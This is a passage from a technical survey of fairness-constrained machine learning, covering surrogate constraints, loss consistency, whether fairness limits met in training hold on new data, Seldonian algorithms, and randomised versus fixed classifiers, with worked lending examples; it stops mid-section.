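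With the plain smoothed step, the trained models almost achieved the required ratio, but with the plain sigmoid they fell far short. The models output probabilities, so with a decision threshold of 0.5 the distance from the threshold is never more than 0.5. The sigmoid of that distance can only range from 0.38 to 0.62, so the ratio between two groups' averages can never be below 0.6. Even a model that accepts every man and no woman would pass the constraint at δ = 0.6. The plain smoothed step has a wider range because it is roughly the predicted probability, which can get close to 0 or 1.

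Khatti and colleagues then multiplied the distance by 50 before applying either function. This puts the sigmoid within 0.05 of the real decision whenever the probability is more than 0.06 from the threshold. With this scaling, the required and achieved ratios matched closely for both surrogates on both data sets. A covariance constraint could also change the ratio, but finding the limit for a particular ratio took trial and error.

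The paper's first theorem explains the benefit of scaling. If every surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1 and the surrogate gap is at most ε, the theorem bounds the real gap by ε + γ. The proof has a small error. If everyone in group 1 has a value of 0.9 and everyone in group 2 has 0.1, then γ is 0.1 and the surrogate gap is 0.8, but the real gap is 1, not 0.9. The correct bound is (ε + γ)/(1 − γ). The difference is minor when ε and γ are small. If both are 0.05, the bound is 10.5 percentage points instead of 10.

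| Training data and limits | Accuracy | Accuracy of the best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, ratio of at least 0.8 | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| Law school, ratio of at least 0.9 | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Adult, ratio of at least 0.8 | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| Adult, ratio of at least 0.9 | 80.8% | 75.6% |
| Adult, ratio of at least 0.8 plus a second fairness limit | 75.7% | 75.6% |

The models in the first four rows met their limits on real decisions. The last row shows that a tight surrogate can enforce a limit faithfully and still produce a model of little use. The network met the ratio and missed the second limit by less than a tenth of a point, but it did so by refusing almost everyone. Its accuracy was 88.8% for women and 69.3% for men, compared with 88.8% and 69.1% for refusing everyone.

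Steep surrogates also have drawbacks. On Adult, an average run on a laptop took 380 minutes with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance. The constraint is not convex, so the solver is not guaranteed to find the best compliant model. A steeper surrogate also has a larger Lipschitz constant, which loosens the bounds that depend on it. The evidence that these surrogates enforce the stated limit is good, but it comes from two data sets, with one protected attribute in each.

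### When a surrogate loss still finds the best compliant rule

So far the surrogate has replaced the constraint. Nearly every learner also uses one, such as the hinge or logistic loss, in place of the error rate. Classical results justify this by showing that, with enough data, minimising a suitable surrogate loss leads to the classifier with the fewest errors, a property known as consistency. But these results assume that the learner may use that classifier, and a fairness constraint usually rules it out.

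Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2026), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, find that the hinge loss is the only common loss that remains consistent when only some decision rules are allowed. An example with exact parity shows the difference. Group 1 makes up 30% of applicants, and 90% of its members would repay. Group 2 makes up the other 70%, and 30% of its members would repay. The lender knows only which group each applicant belongs to, so a single model with equal acceptance rates must accept everyone or refuse everyone.

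| | Accept everyone | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 52% | 48% |
| Lowest average hinge loss | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Lowest average logistic loss | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Refusing everyone makes fewer errors than the other rule. The hinge loss ranks the two rules correctly, but the logistic loss ranks them in the wrong order, however much data the lender has.

The reason is how each loss weighs wrong decisions. If a case is positive with probability η, accepting it instead of refusing it changes the expected error by 1 − 2η. The lowest possible hinge loss changes by the same amount. A wrong decision adds 0.8 to the error for group 1, where η = 0.9, and 0.4 for group 2, where η = 0.3, so a mistake in group 1 counts twice as much. Under the logistic loss, the corresponding amounts are 0.37 and 0.08, a ratio of about 4.5. Without a constraint this distortion is harmless, because the learner can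 make the right decision for each group separately. Under parity, the learner must trade errors in one group against errors in the other, and the logistic loss gives group 1's errors too much weight relative to group 2's.

The theorem supports using the hinge, but only under two conditions. The constraint must apply to the real decisions, so the theorem does not justify a hinge constraint on acceptance rates. The learner must also be free to choose any scores that lead to an allowed rule. If the scores have to be linear in the features, even the hinge can pick the wrong rule.

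Kitagawa and colleagues give two conditions under which a smaller family of score functions is safe. For every allowed rule, the family must contain the function that scores 1 where the rule accepts and −1 where it refuses. Applying any threshold to any function in the family must also produce an allowed rule. If rules must be monotone, the monotone functions satisfy both conditions and form a convex set. A monotone rule might, for example, never refuse an applicant while accepting an otherwise identical one with a lower income. For parity, the second condition means that the groups' acceptance rates must match at every threshold, and such functions do not generally form a convex set.

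Even with a safe family, the guarantee holds only if the surrogate is minimised exactly. In one of their examples, half the cases are always positive and half always negative, but a monotonicity rule forbids accepting the positives without the negatives. The best allowed rule has 50% error and a hinge loss of 1. A model that scores the positives −0.01 and the negatives 0.01 has a hinge loss of 1.01, only 1% above the minimum, but gets every case wrong. Gradient descent generally stops near a minimum rather than exactly at it, so this limitation also applies in practice.

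### The surrogate inside the exact method

In practice, the oracle in the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues also uses a surrogate, often a weighted logistic loss. Kitagawa and colleagues show that weighting the examples is equivalent to changing the population they come from, so their results carry over to this step. If the family of models contains the best rule for those weights, minimising the logistic loss will find it with enough data. Otherwise, the returned model can be far from the best.

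Suppose a model has one parameter w and scores a case as w times its single feature x. Three applicants with x = 1 should be accepted, and one with x = 10 should be refused. Any positive w accepts all four, for an error of 25%, while any negative w refuses all four, for an error of 75%. The logistic loss is lowest at a negative w because the applicant with x = 10 affects it more than the other three together, and the same is true of the hinge loss. The oracle's error τ is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

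The stopping test does not detect this poor model, because the algorithm measures how much the learner could still gain by calling the same oracle again. The oracle returns the same model, so the measured gain is zero. The constraint player's side of the test is sound because it relies on counted decisions. A surrogate inside the oracle therefore puts accuracy at risk, but the measured compliance on the training data remains correct. A loose surrogate constraint is a more serious problem because it puts compliance itself at risk.

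*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* designs a loss specifically for this step. For a person in group a with true class y, every possible answer i gets a value: 1 if i is correct and 0 otherwise, adjusted by the multipliers for the answer's effect on the constraints. A constant κ makes all the values positive. The model outputs a probability qᵢ for each answer, and the loss is

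−Σ (value of i + κ) × log qᵢ.

At the minimum, each qᵢ is proportional to the expected value of answer i plus κ. The answer with the highest probability therefore minimises the Lagrangian, which makes the loss "calibrated" for the fairness problem. The loss also keeps the different penalties for different wrong answers, unlike the relabelling step of Boubekraoui and colleagues.

The lender's multiplier of 0.4 lowered the value of accepting someone in group 1 by 0.8. For an applicant in that group who repays with probability η, accepting is worth η − 0.8 and refusing is worth 1 − η, so the lender should accept only if η is above 0.9. With κ = 1, the ideal output for accepting is (η + 0.2)/2.2. This is 52% at η = 0.95 and 48% at η = 0.85, so the decision changes at the right point. But κ also compresses a 10-point difference in η to less than 5 points in the output, so small errors in the model's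 probabilities can more easily flip decisions.

Calibration again assumes that the model can represent the ideal scores. The theorem for the whole algorithm accounts for imperfect training by adding the oracle's average error to the players' possible gains, but it does not bound that error for a network trained by a few gradient steps per round. The paper's experiments show a good trade-off between accuracy and fairness on four data sets. They do not isolate the benefit of the new loss, because they omit the original reduction, which handles only two classes.

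*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) includes one direct check of how much is lost in practice when the oracle uses a surrogate. Its algorithm limits the error of the worst-off group, and both players used the logistic loss to predict which customers of a Portuguese bank would open a term deposit. The trade-off between overall error and the worst group's error was a smooth convex curve when measured by that loss, as the theory predicts, and had a similar shape when measured by actual mistakes. The paper concludes that the logistic loss was a good stand-in for counting errors on that data set, and does not extend the conclusion to others.

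## Whether constraints met in training hold on new data

Counting a model's decisions shows whether it meets a limit on the training data, but the lender's obligation concerns future applicants. Training usually pushes a model up to its limit, because stopping short would reduce accuracy. Even a small difference between the sample and the population can then put the model over the limit.

### Why small groups are the hardest to protect

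An average over n people typically misses the population average by an amount proportional to 1/√n, which is why the sampling terms in the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues are largest for the smallest groups. In a sample of 10,000 records, a group that makes up 2% has only 200 members. If the group's true acceptance rate is 40%, the standard error of its measured rate is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for the same rate over all the records. A model that exactly meets a 5-point limit on the gap in acceptance rates in the sample could easily have a true gap of 8 points.

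Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) show in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that if a model has to meet one binding limit on the sample, the probability that it also meets the limit on the population approaches one half as the sample grows, although the violations get smaller.

That result assumes smooth functions and a single best solution. Flexible models can do worse because they can also fit chance patterns in the training sample. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image-recognition networks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The difference between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for classification error. A network that classifies every training example correctly has an error rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds on the training data. The constraint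 never binds and its multiplier stays at zero, so training does nothing to reduce unfairness on new cases.

Their remedy is to push examples from small groups further from the decision boundary. For a class with n examples, of which nₐ belong to group a, they compute an adjusted size ñ from

1/√ñ = 1/√n + α Σ 1/√nₐ,

where α is the importance of fairness. The required distance is proportional to ñ^(−1/4). If a class has 9,800 examples from one group and 200 from the other, and α is 1, its adjusted size is only about 121, and the distance is three times what it would be with α = 0. The rule comes from minimising an upper bound, so it is a reasoned guess about where to put the boundary and does not certify the result.

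### Separate data for the constraint player

Practitioners usually choose a model's hyperparameters on validation data that was not used to fit its parameters. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) treat the multipliers the same way. The learner uses the training data, and the constraint player measures violations on a separate validation set. They build on the proxy-Lagrangian, which already lets the two players have different objectives.

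Theorem 1 assumes an oracle and a finite grid of possible constraint weights. The oracle uses only the training data to return one model for each grid point. The list of possible models is therefore fixed before the validation data are used, and only these models need accurate validation measurements. The size of the list depends on the number of constraints m, not on the number of parameters in each model.

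The resulting mixture violates each limit on the population by at most ε/λ̄₀ + G. Here ε is the optimisation error and λ̄₀ is the average weight on the loss, as before. G is the largest difference between a validation average and its population value for any iterate. With probability 1 − δ,

G < B × √[(m log(10B′/ε) + log(2m/δ)) / (2n)],

where n is the number of validation records, B is the range of the constraint functions, and B′ is the largest absolute value of any loss or proxy. With four constraints, B = B′ = 1, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, 10,000 validation records give a bound of 4 points, even for an enormous network.

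The bound is still loose for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the sample, writing its acceptance rate as an average over everyone means counting each acceptance in the group 50 times. B and B′ are then at least 50, and the bound exceeds 200 points. Treating the group's 200 members as a separate sample would still give a bound of about 29 points.

Model complexity still matters for the loss, which the learner measures on the training data. It also affects the theorem's lower bound on λ̄₀.

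Theorem 2 replaces the oracle with gradient descent and drops the grid from the algorithm. It requires the loss and the proxies to be strongly convex, so that similar constraint weights lead to models with similar parameters. Every iterate is then close to some model on a grid that exists only in the proof. The proof also assumes that the real constraints have a Lipschitz constant L with respect to the parameters, so that models with similar parameters have similar constraint values. This adds 2Lε√(2/μ) to the bound on G, where μ measures the strength of the convexity. With L = 1 and ε = μ = 0.01, the extra term is 28 points, so the optimisation has to be much more accurate. Yes-or-no rates have no such L, so the theorem's bound on G does not apply to them.

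Cotter and colleagues therefore tested the idea as a heuristic, using real rates and a simpler algorithm with no guarantee. The comparison method gave both players all the training records. The table shows test error and the worst test violation in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs.

| Data set | No constraints | Same data for both players | Separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities | 14.2%, 30.0 | 17.3%, 2.2 | 19.9%, none |
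| Matching business listings | 15.6%, 27.8 | 22.2%, 7.3 | 22.1%, 7.2 |
| Adult | 15.6%, 7.5 | 15.6%, 1.1 | 16.9%, 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 35.3%, 4.6 | 35.3%, 3.8 | 37.8%, 0.4 |

The COMPAS results show most clearly why separate data helps. The unconstrained neural network violated the limits by only 0.4 points on its training data, but by 4.6 points on the test data. When both players used the same data, the constraint player had almost no violation to correct. Using separate data exposed the violation and nearly removed it, but raised the error by 2.5 points. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the learner now fits its parameters to half as many records.

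Using separate data made no difference for business listings, which had 19 constraints. The mixture violated a constraint by 4 points even on the validation data, so poor generalisation was only part of the problem. In a simulated task that required the model to recognise at least 97% of positives, separate data helped most with the largest networks.

### A sample that rules out the best model

Sampling error can also mislead a learner about which models the limits allow. Chamon and colleagues give an example in which this happens almost surely, however large the sample. The only two models have parameters (θ₁, θ₂) of (1, 1) and (1, 0), with expected losses of 1/16 and 1/8. Both meet the population limits, θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1, so the learner should choose (1, 1), which has the lower expected loss.

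Each record also contains a random number τ, spread evenly between −½ and ½. Its population average is zero, but its sample average τ̄ is not, and the limits on the sample become

θ₁ ≥ 1 + τ̄θ₂ and θ₂ ≤ 1 + τ̄θ₁.

The model (1, 1) fails the first limit if τ̄ is positive and the second if τ̄ is negative. The model (1, 0) passes both limits in either case. Since τ̄ is nonzero with probability one, the learner picks (1, 0), even though it has twice the loss. With a million records, τ̄ would be tiny, but the learner would still make the same choice.

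The example is designed to be fragile. The better model meets both limits with no margin, and the same noise affects both. If each limit were checked on its own independent sample, (1, 1) would pass a quarter of the time.

Loosening both limits by a small ξ solves this. With 10,000 records, τ̄ has a standard error of about 0.003, so ξ = 0.01 would almost always admit (1, 1). But in general a looser limit also admits models that violate the original limit by ξ or more. If the optimisation problem is not convex, even a slightly looser limit may admit a model with a much lower loss, so the result may be a poor guide to the best compliant loss. Chamon and colleagues add that tight estimates of the necessary ξ are rarely available.

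Tightening the limits makes compliance on the population more likely, but it discards compliant models and can leave none. In the example, requiring θ₁ ≥ 1.01 would exclude both models. There is therefore a reason to tighten the limits when the learner must comply, and to loosen them when it is to be compared with the best compliant model.

### Choosing the probability of compliance

Rigollet and Tong tightened their cap by the same amount for every model. Xue and colleagues point out that a uniform correction is needlessly strict for models whose constraint values vary little. They use a margin of error that depends on the model and require

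sample average + z × σ/√n ≤ limit,

where σ is the standard deviation of the constraint function and z comes from the normal distribution. For a 95% chance of compliance, z is 1.645.

For the 200-member group in the earlier example, this correction to the acceptance gap is 5.8 points. A lender with a 5-point limit would have to train for a gap of −0.8 points, which slightly favours the group it is trying to protect. If it tightened the limit in both directions, no model could meet both limits.

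The corrected constraint is generally not convex, even when the original is. Xue and colleagues replace it with a worst case over slight reweightings of the data. Reweighting can raise the average more when the constraint function varies more, which reproduces the term z × σ/√n without the need to estimate σ. The new constraint is convex if the original was, and solving it takes a similar amount of computation to other worst-case methods.

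Logistic regressions were trained on the Adult dataset to keep the gap in acceptance rates between men and women below a limit, set between 1 and 5 percentage points. Over 100 repetitions, models from ordinary constrained training exceeded the limit on test data about half the time. The calibrated versions met it about as often as requested, at targets of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. Calibrating for 95% compliance added about 2 percentage points of error compared with ordinary constrained training.

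The theorem holds only in the limit of large samples and assumes twice-differentiable functions and a unique solution, so it covers neither real rates nor typical neural networks. On the Adult dataset, Xue and colleagues used a surrogate for the gradient and the real rate for the multiplier. Constraints are also less likely to all hold when there are more of them. If ten independent constraints each hold with 95% probability, all ten hold only about 60% of the time, so each needs a stricter setting.

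### One final test, with the option of no answer

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), place the requirement on the training algorithm instead of on a particular model. If a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns from data D, and g measures how far that model exceeds a limit, they require

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

They call algorithms with this property Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Their algorithms split the data in two and use the first part to find one candidate model that is accurate and likely to pass a later test. The test uses the second part to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's violation. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

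The algorithm chooses the candidate without using the test data, so the guarantee needs no assumption about the complexity of the model, the shape of the loss or the quality of the optimiser. Suppose a lender must keep a group's refusal rate below 40%, with 95% confidence, and has 200 members of the group in its test data. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, adds 8.7 points to the measured rate, so the candidate passes only if the measured rate is at most 31.3%. A t-test would allow about 34%, but its confidence level is only approximate for finite samples. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

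One experiment used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict grades from entrance exams. Standard regressions overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The two quasi-Seldonian versions kept the groups' average prediction errors within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. A second experiment predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian classifiers satisfied all five without much loss of accuracy. Fairlearn, which implements the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues, and a method by Zafar and colleagues each violated at least one. This comparison somewhat favours the Seldonian methods, because the other two aim to meet the limit on the training sample and would be expected to exceed it often on new data.

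*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that because returning no model counts as compliance, an algorithm could satisfy the requirement by never returning one. It therefore also requires consistency, meaning that if a compliant model exists, the probability of returning one must approach 1 as the amount of data grows. The amount of data needed depends on the problem. In a synthetic hiring example in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a quasi-Seldonian regression needed about 1,500 training points before it returned a model more often than not.

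Because an algorithm can decline to return a model, δ limits how often it returns a violating model across all runs, including those that return nothing. If it returns a model in only 10% of runs, half of those models could break the limit and the overall violation rate would still be 5%. A lender that receives a model therefore cannot conclude from δ = 5% alone that the model complies with 95% probability. The lender also cannot rely on the test if it keeps training new candidates and testing them on the same data until one passes, because the choice of model then depends on that data.

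### A benchmark for neural networks

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová et al., ICLR 2026) compared several recent algorithms by training networks on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The Oklahoma constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people to 0.005. The Virginia constraint required the loss for each of five marital-status groups to be within 0.05 of the average over groups.

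Two of the algorithms are augmented Lagrangian methods, which add a quadratic penalty to the usual multiplier terms, and one of these, SSL-ALM, also adds a smoothing term. Switching Subgradient takes a step to lower the loss when the constraints hold and to lower the violation when they don't. Stochastic Ghost chooses its direction at each step by solving a small constrained problem. No existing algorithm is guaranteed to converge in this setting, where the loss and constraints are random, non-smooth and non-convex.

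The table gives loss and average violation on the validation data that Kliachkin and colleagues used to choose each algorithm's settings. For Virginia, the violation is for the worst group.

| Method | Oklahoma: loss, violation | Virginia: loss, violation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.406, 0.020 | 0.432, 0.075 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.539, 0.004 | 0.512, 0.001 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.445, 0.007 | not tested |
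| SSL-ALM | 0.447, 0.007 | 0.530, 0.000 |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.567, 0.003 | 0.519, 0.001 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.475, 0.015 | 0.587, 0.007 |

On the Virginia test data, all three constrained methods stayed within the limits. The network trained with a fixed penalty met every limit in training but eventually broke the limit for divorced people on the test data. On the Oklahoma data, both augmented Lagrangian methods met the limit in training, but the difference between the groups' losses drifted slightly in one direction on the test data. Switching Subgradient kept closest to the limit but did not lower the loss as far as the other methods. It still learned to predict incomes, with a test error of 21.2%, compared with 20.9% without constraints.

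The Oklahoma limit may be too tight to check with validation and test sets of 1,792 people each. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the measured difference between two groups has a standard error of at least 0.024, almost five times the limit.

Limits on losses also had little effect on decisions. The gap in predicted high earners between white and non-white people in Oklahoma was about 20 points on the test data without constraints. It was 12 points with the plain augmented Lagrangian, 17 with SSL-ALM and Stochastic Ghost, and 21 with Switching Subgradient.

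### When the population changes

All the guarantees above assume that new cases come from the same population as the data. If only the sizes of the groups change, each group's acceptance rate stays the same, and so does the gap between them. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when the share of positive outcomes changes within each group, some fairness criteria carry over exactly while others can drift, even though the classifier stays the same.

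Suppose a model accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. If half of each group would repay, both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%. Now suppose the share who would repay falls to 30% in group 2, but the people who would repay and those who would default each look the same to the model as before. The model still accepts 80% of the first and 20% of the second, so equalised odds still holds, but group 2's acceptance rate falls to 38%, 12 points below group 1's.

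Recent high-confidence methods have not removed the assumption. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) transforms data so that any later model's acceptance gap stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. The guarantee still holds if the outcomes change, because the acceptance gap does not depend on them, but not if the features or the groups change. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) audits a classifier against the least fair population within a set distance of the sample. If the distance and the sample size meet certain conditions, the unfairness in this worst case is, with high probability, at least as high as the true unfairness. The auditor must still decide how far the population might shift.

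A constraint can also fail because it applies to predictions instead of outcomes. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) imposed demographic parity on predicted outcomes in income data. The disparity seemed to vanish, but about a third of it remained in the true outcomes, and more data would not have removed it.

New labels can restore a guarantee after a shift, but the system may then have to decline many more requests. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests systems that answer only when they can certify a level of precision. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of an outdated policy fell to 75%. Reweighting the data with the exact new proportions restored it to 94%, but the system answered only 46% of requests. Reweighting cannot help if the requests look the same but the correct answers have changed. After a 5% change of this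 kind, recalibrating with fresh labels brought precision back to 91% but roughly halved the share of requests answered. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

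## Whether an average over models protects the person being judged

A mixture can meet its limits even if every model in it breaks them. Suppose model P accepts 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, while model Q accepts 30% and 50%. Their gaps are +20 and −20 points, so a mixture that uses each half the time accepts 40% of both groups in expectation and satisfies demographic parity exactly. But either model the lender draws has a 20-point gap. The training theorems limit only the expected gap. The realised gap, which applicants experience, also depends on how often the lender draws a model.

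### How often to draw

If the lender draws a new model at random for each decision, it uses P for about half the applicants in each group and Q for the rest. With 1,000 applicants per group, the realised gap is close to zero, and its standard error is about 2 points. This keeps the whole guarantee, but a person who applies twice may get different answers.

The lender could instead draw once for each person and store the result, so that a repeated application gets the same answer. Different people still get independent draws, so the realised gap is again close to zero, but two people with identical applications can still get different answers.

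If the lender draws one model at deployment and uses it for everyone, identical applications always get identical answers. But the gap is then 20 points for as long as that model is in use, and the gap of zero is only an average over the models the lender might have drawn. With the earlier mixture of A and B, the lender would have a 25% chance of deploying A, whose gap exceeds the 5-point limit by 15 points.

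Capping the average absolute gap would rule out the mixture of P and Q, and this cap is still linear in the mixing weights. However, the mixture of A and B would pass, so the cap doesn't ensure that a single drawn model complies. The lender could mix only models that each comply, but the mixture would be no more accurate than the best of them.

### Objections to random decisions

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) lists practical reasons to avoid random classifiers: they are hard to test, debug and visualise. They can also be useless against someone who can try repeatedly. If a spam filter stops each copy of a message with 99% probability, a spammer who sends 300 copies has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

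Repeated attempts can also push the gap in acceptance rates past the fairness limit. Suppose that in group 1 model A accepts everyone model B accepts, plus some others, and that in group 2 B accepts everyone A accepts, plus some others. If every refused applicant keeps applying and the lender randomly draws a model each time, it eventually accepts everyone whom either model would accept, which is 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. The gap is then 10 points, although each round of decisions meets the 5-point limit in expectation. Drawing a model only once per person prevents this, as long as people cannot apply under a new identity.

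Randomising also conflicts with the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. Braverman and Garg (2020) point out in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that in some settings the law may forbid it by requiring identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. Elenter and colleagues add that randomising makes decisions harder to explain. The lender can explain why model A refused someone, but its only reason for using A instead of B is the random draw. An auditor can reproduce the decision only if the lender recorded which model it used.

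All these objections concern people about whom the models disagree. If every model in the mixture accepts an applicant, the draw makes no difference.

### Lotteries when claims are close

Some philosophers consider a lottery fairer than a fixed rule when there isn't enough of a good for everyone who deserves it. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply John Broome's theory of fairness to algorithms. In this theory, a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it, for example because of need or merit. A stronger claim should bring a better chance, but it should not override a weaker one. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim meets both conditions, whereas always choosing the person with the strongest claim gives everyone else no chance.

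Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of survival with it are 51% and 49%. Always choosing the first patient ignores a claim that is almost as strong, whereas a lottery weighted by those chances could select either patient. Brad Hooker objects that if the chances were 99% and 1%, it would be very unfair for the second patient to win. The lottery lowers the expected survival rate by about one percentage point in both cases, so his objection is about the unfairness of that result, not the average loss.

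Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and randomises the rest among people near the cut-off. They simulated a case with places for a quarter of the applicants, half of them allocated by lottery. With normally distributed claims, this lowered expected utility by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, it also reduced the share of people whom all of them refused by over 20%, because deterministic rankings tend to exclude the same people everywhere. If three employers each interview the top quarter of the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview. If each employer instead picks a quarter of the applicants by an independent lottery with equal chances, 42% get none.

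They also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to assist people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone all the models ranked in the top quarter, and held a lottery among those only some of the models ranked there. With random forests, 64.1% of the people selected were in the target group, compared with 64.3% when the top quarter was selected without a lottery, even though the lottery decided almost a third of the places.

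This is a good defence of lotteries, but only a partial defence of mixtures from constrained training. In the Swiss test, a person's chance rose with the number of models that ranked them highly, so it reflected the evidence about their claim. The lender's mixing weights are instead set to bring the acceptance gap to 5 points. An applicant whom only B accepts has a 75% chance of acceptance, and one whom only A accepts has 25%, even if the second is more likely to repay. This breaks Broome's condition that stronger claims should have better chances. Jain and colleagues also restrict their argument to scarce goods and exclude criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a separate judgement and does not compete with the others.

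### Fixed models can be arbitrary too

A single fixed model may only hide the randomness, because the choice of model can itself depend on chance. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regressions on different samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 gave the same prediction for one defendant, but they split evenly on another. They define self-consistency as the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person, which is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. For random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so a single fixed model's prediction for those people is effectively a coin toss made during training.

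Fairness constraints can make individual predictions more arbitrary. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, predicted student performance with random forests that differed only in their random seeds. The forests mostly agreed until the researchers applied fairness methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' reduction. Afterwards, predictions were still consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. The change did not show in the accuracy and fairness scores.

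A fairness constraint can increase disagreement between models, even though it excludes some of them. Long and colleagues give an example with a single threshold. The best threshold overall breaks the fairness limit, and the best two that comply lie on either side of it, with equal accuracy and equal fairness. The decision for anyone who falls between these two depends on which one the developer happens to choose. Long and colleagues also prove that equal accuracy across groups does not limit such disagreement. Twenty models can each have 5% error and be equally accurate across groups, even if there is no person on whom all 20 agree.

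These results weaken the objection that a mixture replaces a principled decision with a random one. But a fixed model still gives the same answer to the same application, so a rejected applicant can't get accepted by resubmitting it. People can also examine and challenge a fixed model.

A majority vote among many models is still arbitrary when the models are almost evenly split, because a different set of models could reverse a vote of 51 to 50. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system decline to predict when self-consistency is below a chosen level, such as 0.75. With random forests on COMPAS, almost half of the test cases would get no prediction. On Adult, the system's error was 8% on the cases it did predict, compared with 17% for individual forests, and would have been almost 40% on the cases it declined. It declined men more often than women. Someone still has to decide the declined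 cases by other means.

### Applicants who respond to the mixture

Randomising can discourage people from spending effort merely to look qualified. In an example from Braverman and Garg, scores run from 1 to 100, people with at least 50 are qualified, and raising a score by one point takes effort equal to a third of the value of being accepted. The most efficient fixed threshold is 52. People with scores of 50 or 51 then make the effort to reach it, while people with 49 do not find it worthwhile. Everyone is classified correctly, but if there is one person at each score, the qualified people together waste effort equal to the value of one acceptance.

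Suppose the institution instead accepts people with a score of 49 a third of the time, those with 50 two-thirds of the time, and everyone with 51 or more. Each extra point now raises the chance of acceptance by at most a third, which is not enough to justify the effort of getting it, so nobody gains by manipulating their score. The expected number of errors is two-thirds, which is less than the effort wasted under the fixed threshold. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, the most efficient random rule never gives people an incentive to manipulate.

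However, the institution has an incentive to abandon this rule. Once nobody manipulates their score, a fixed threshold of 50 would be perfectly accurate. If applicants expect the institution to switch to that threshold, they will start manipulating again. The benefit therefore depends on a binding commitment to randomise, which is especially hard to sustain when many institutions share the same applicants.

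Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider mixtures of models of any kind, with a model drawn afresh for each prediction. The best mixture is at least as accurate as the best fixed model, because it can put all its weight on that model. They also state that it is strictly more accurate when the best fixed models make some errors and two of those models require different manipulations, so applicants cannot prepare for both.

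The proof of this stronger result assumes that the applicants' best response to a model is also the worst one for the learner, which is not true in general. Randomising discourages qualified applicants as well as unqualified ones. Suppose a qualified applicant can satisfy either one of two models, but not both, by spending 0.6 of the value of acceptance. If the learner uses one fixed model, the applicant satisfies it and is correctly accepted. With an equal mixture, satisfying one model would bring only a 50% chance of acceptance, which is worth less than the 0.6 spent, so the applicant satisfies neither and both models wrongly refuse. In this example, no mixture of the two models does better than one fixed model.

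It also matters whether applicants respond before or after the model is drawn. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) studies a learner that updates its rule as applicants arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary chooses. If applicants see only the probabilities and respond before the draw, the learner's regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. For example, if each applicant could freely imitate any of ten other profiles, and the best fixed model would make 100 mistakes, the adversary could force about 500. If the learner instead draws a model and shows it to the applicant before they respond, there are algorithms whose regret per applicant shrinks towards zero. In this setting, keeping the adversary uncertain about the next model helps, but keeping the applicant uncertain does not.

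In Braverman and Garg's example, a hidden draw is better because the institution already knows the population and the cost of manipulation. Ahmadi and colleagues study a learner that must find a good rule while facing the worst possible sequence of applicants. Neither result shows that a mixture trained only to meet a fairness limit will resist manipulation, because its weights are set without considering the cost of manipulation.

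### Turning a mixture into one fixed rule

Let f(x) be the probability that the mixture accepts a person with features x, which is the total weight of the models that accept them. A fixed rule must turn each f(x) into a yes or a no while keeping the overall rates nearly the same.

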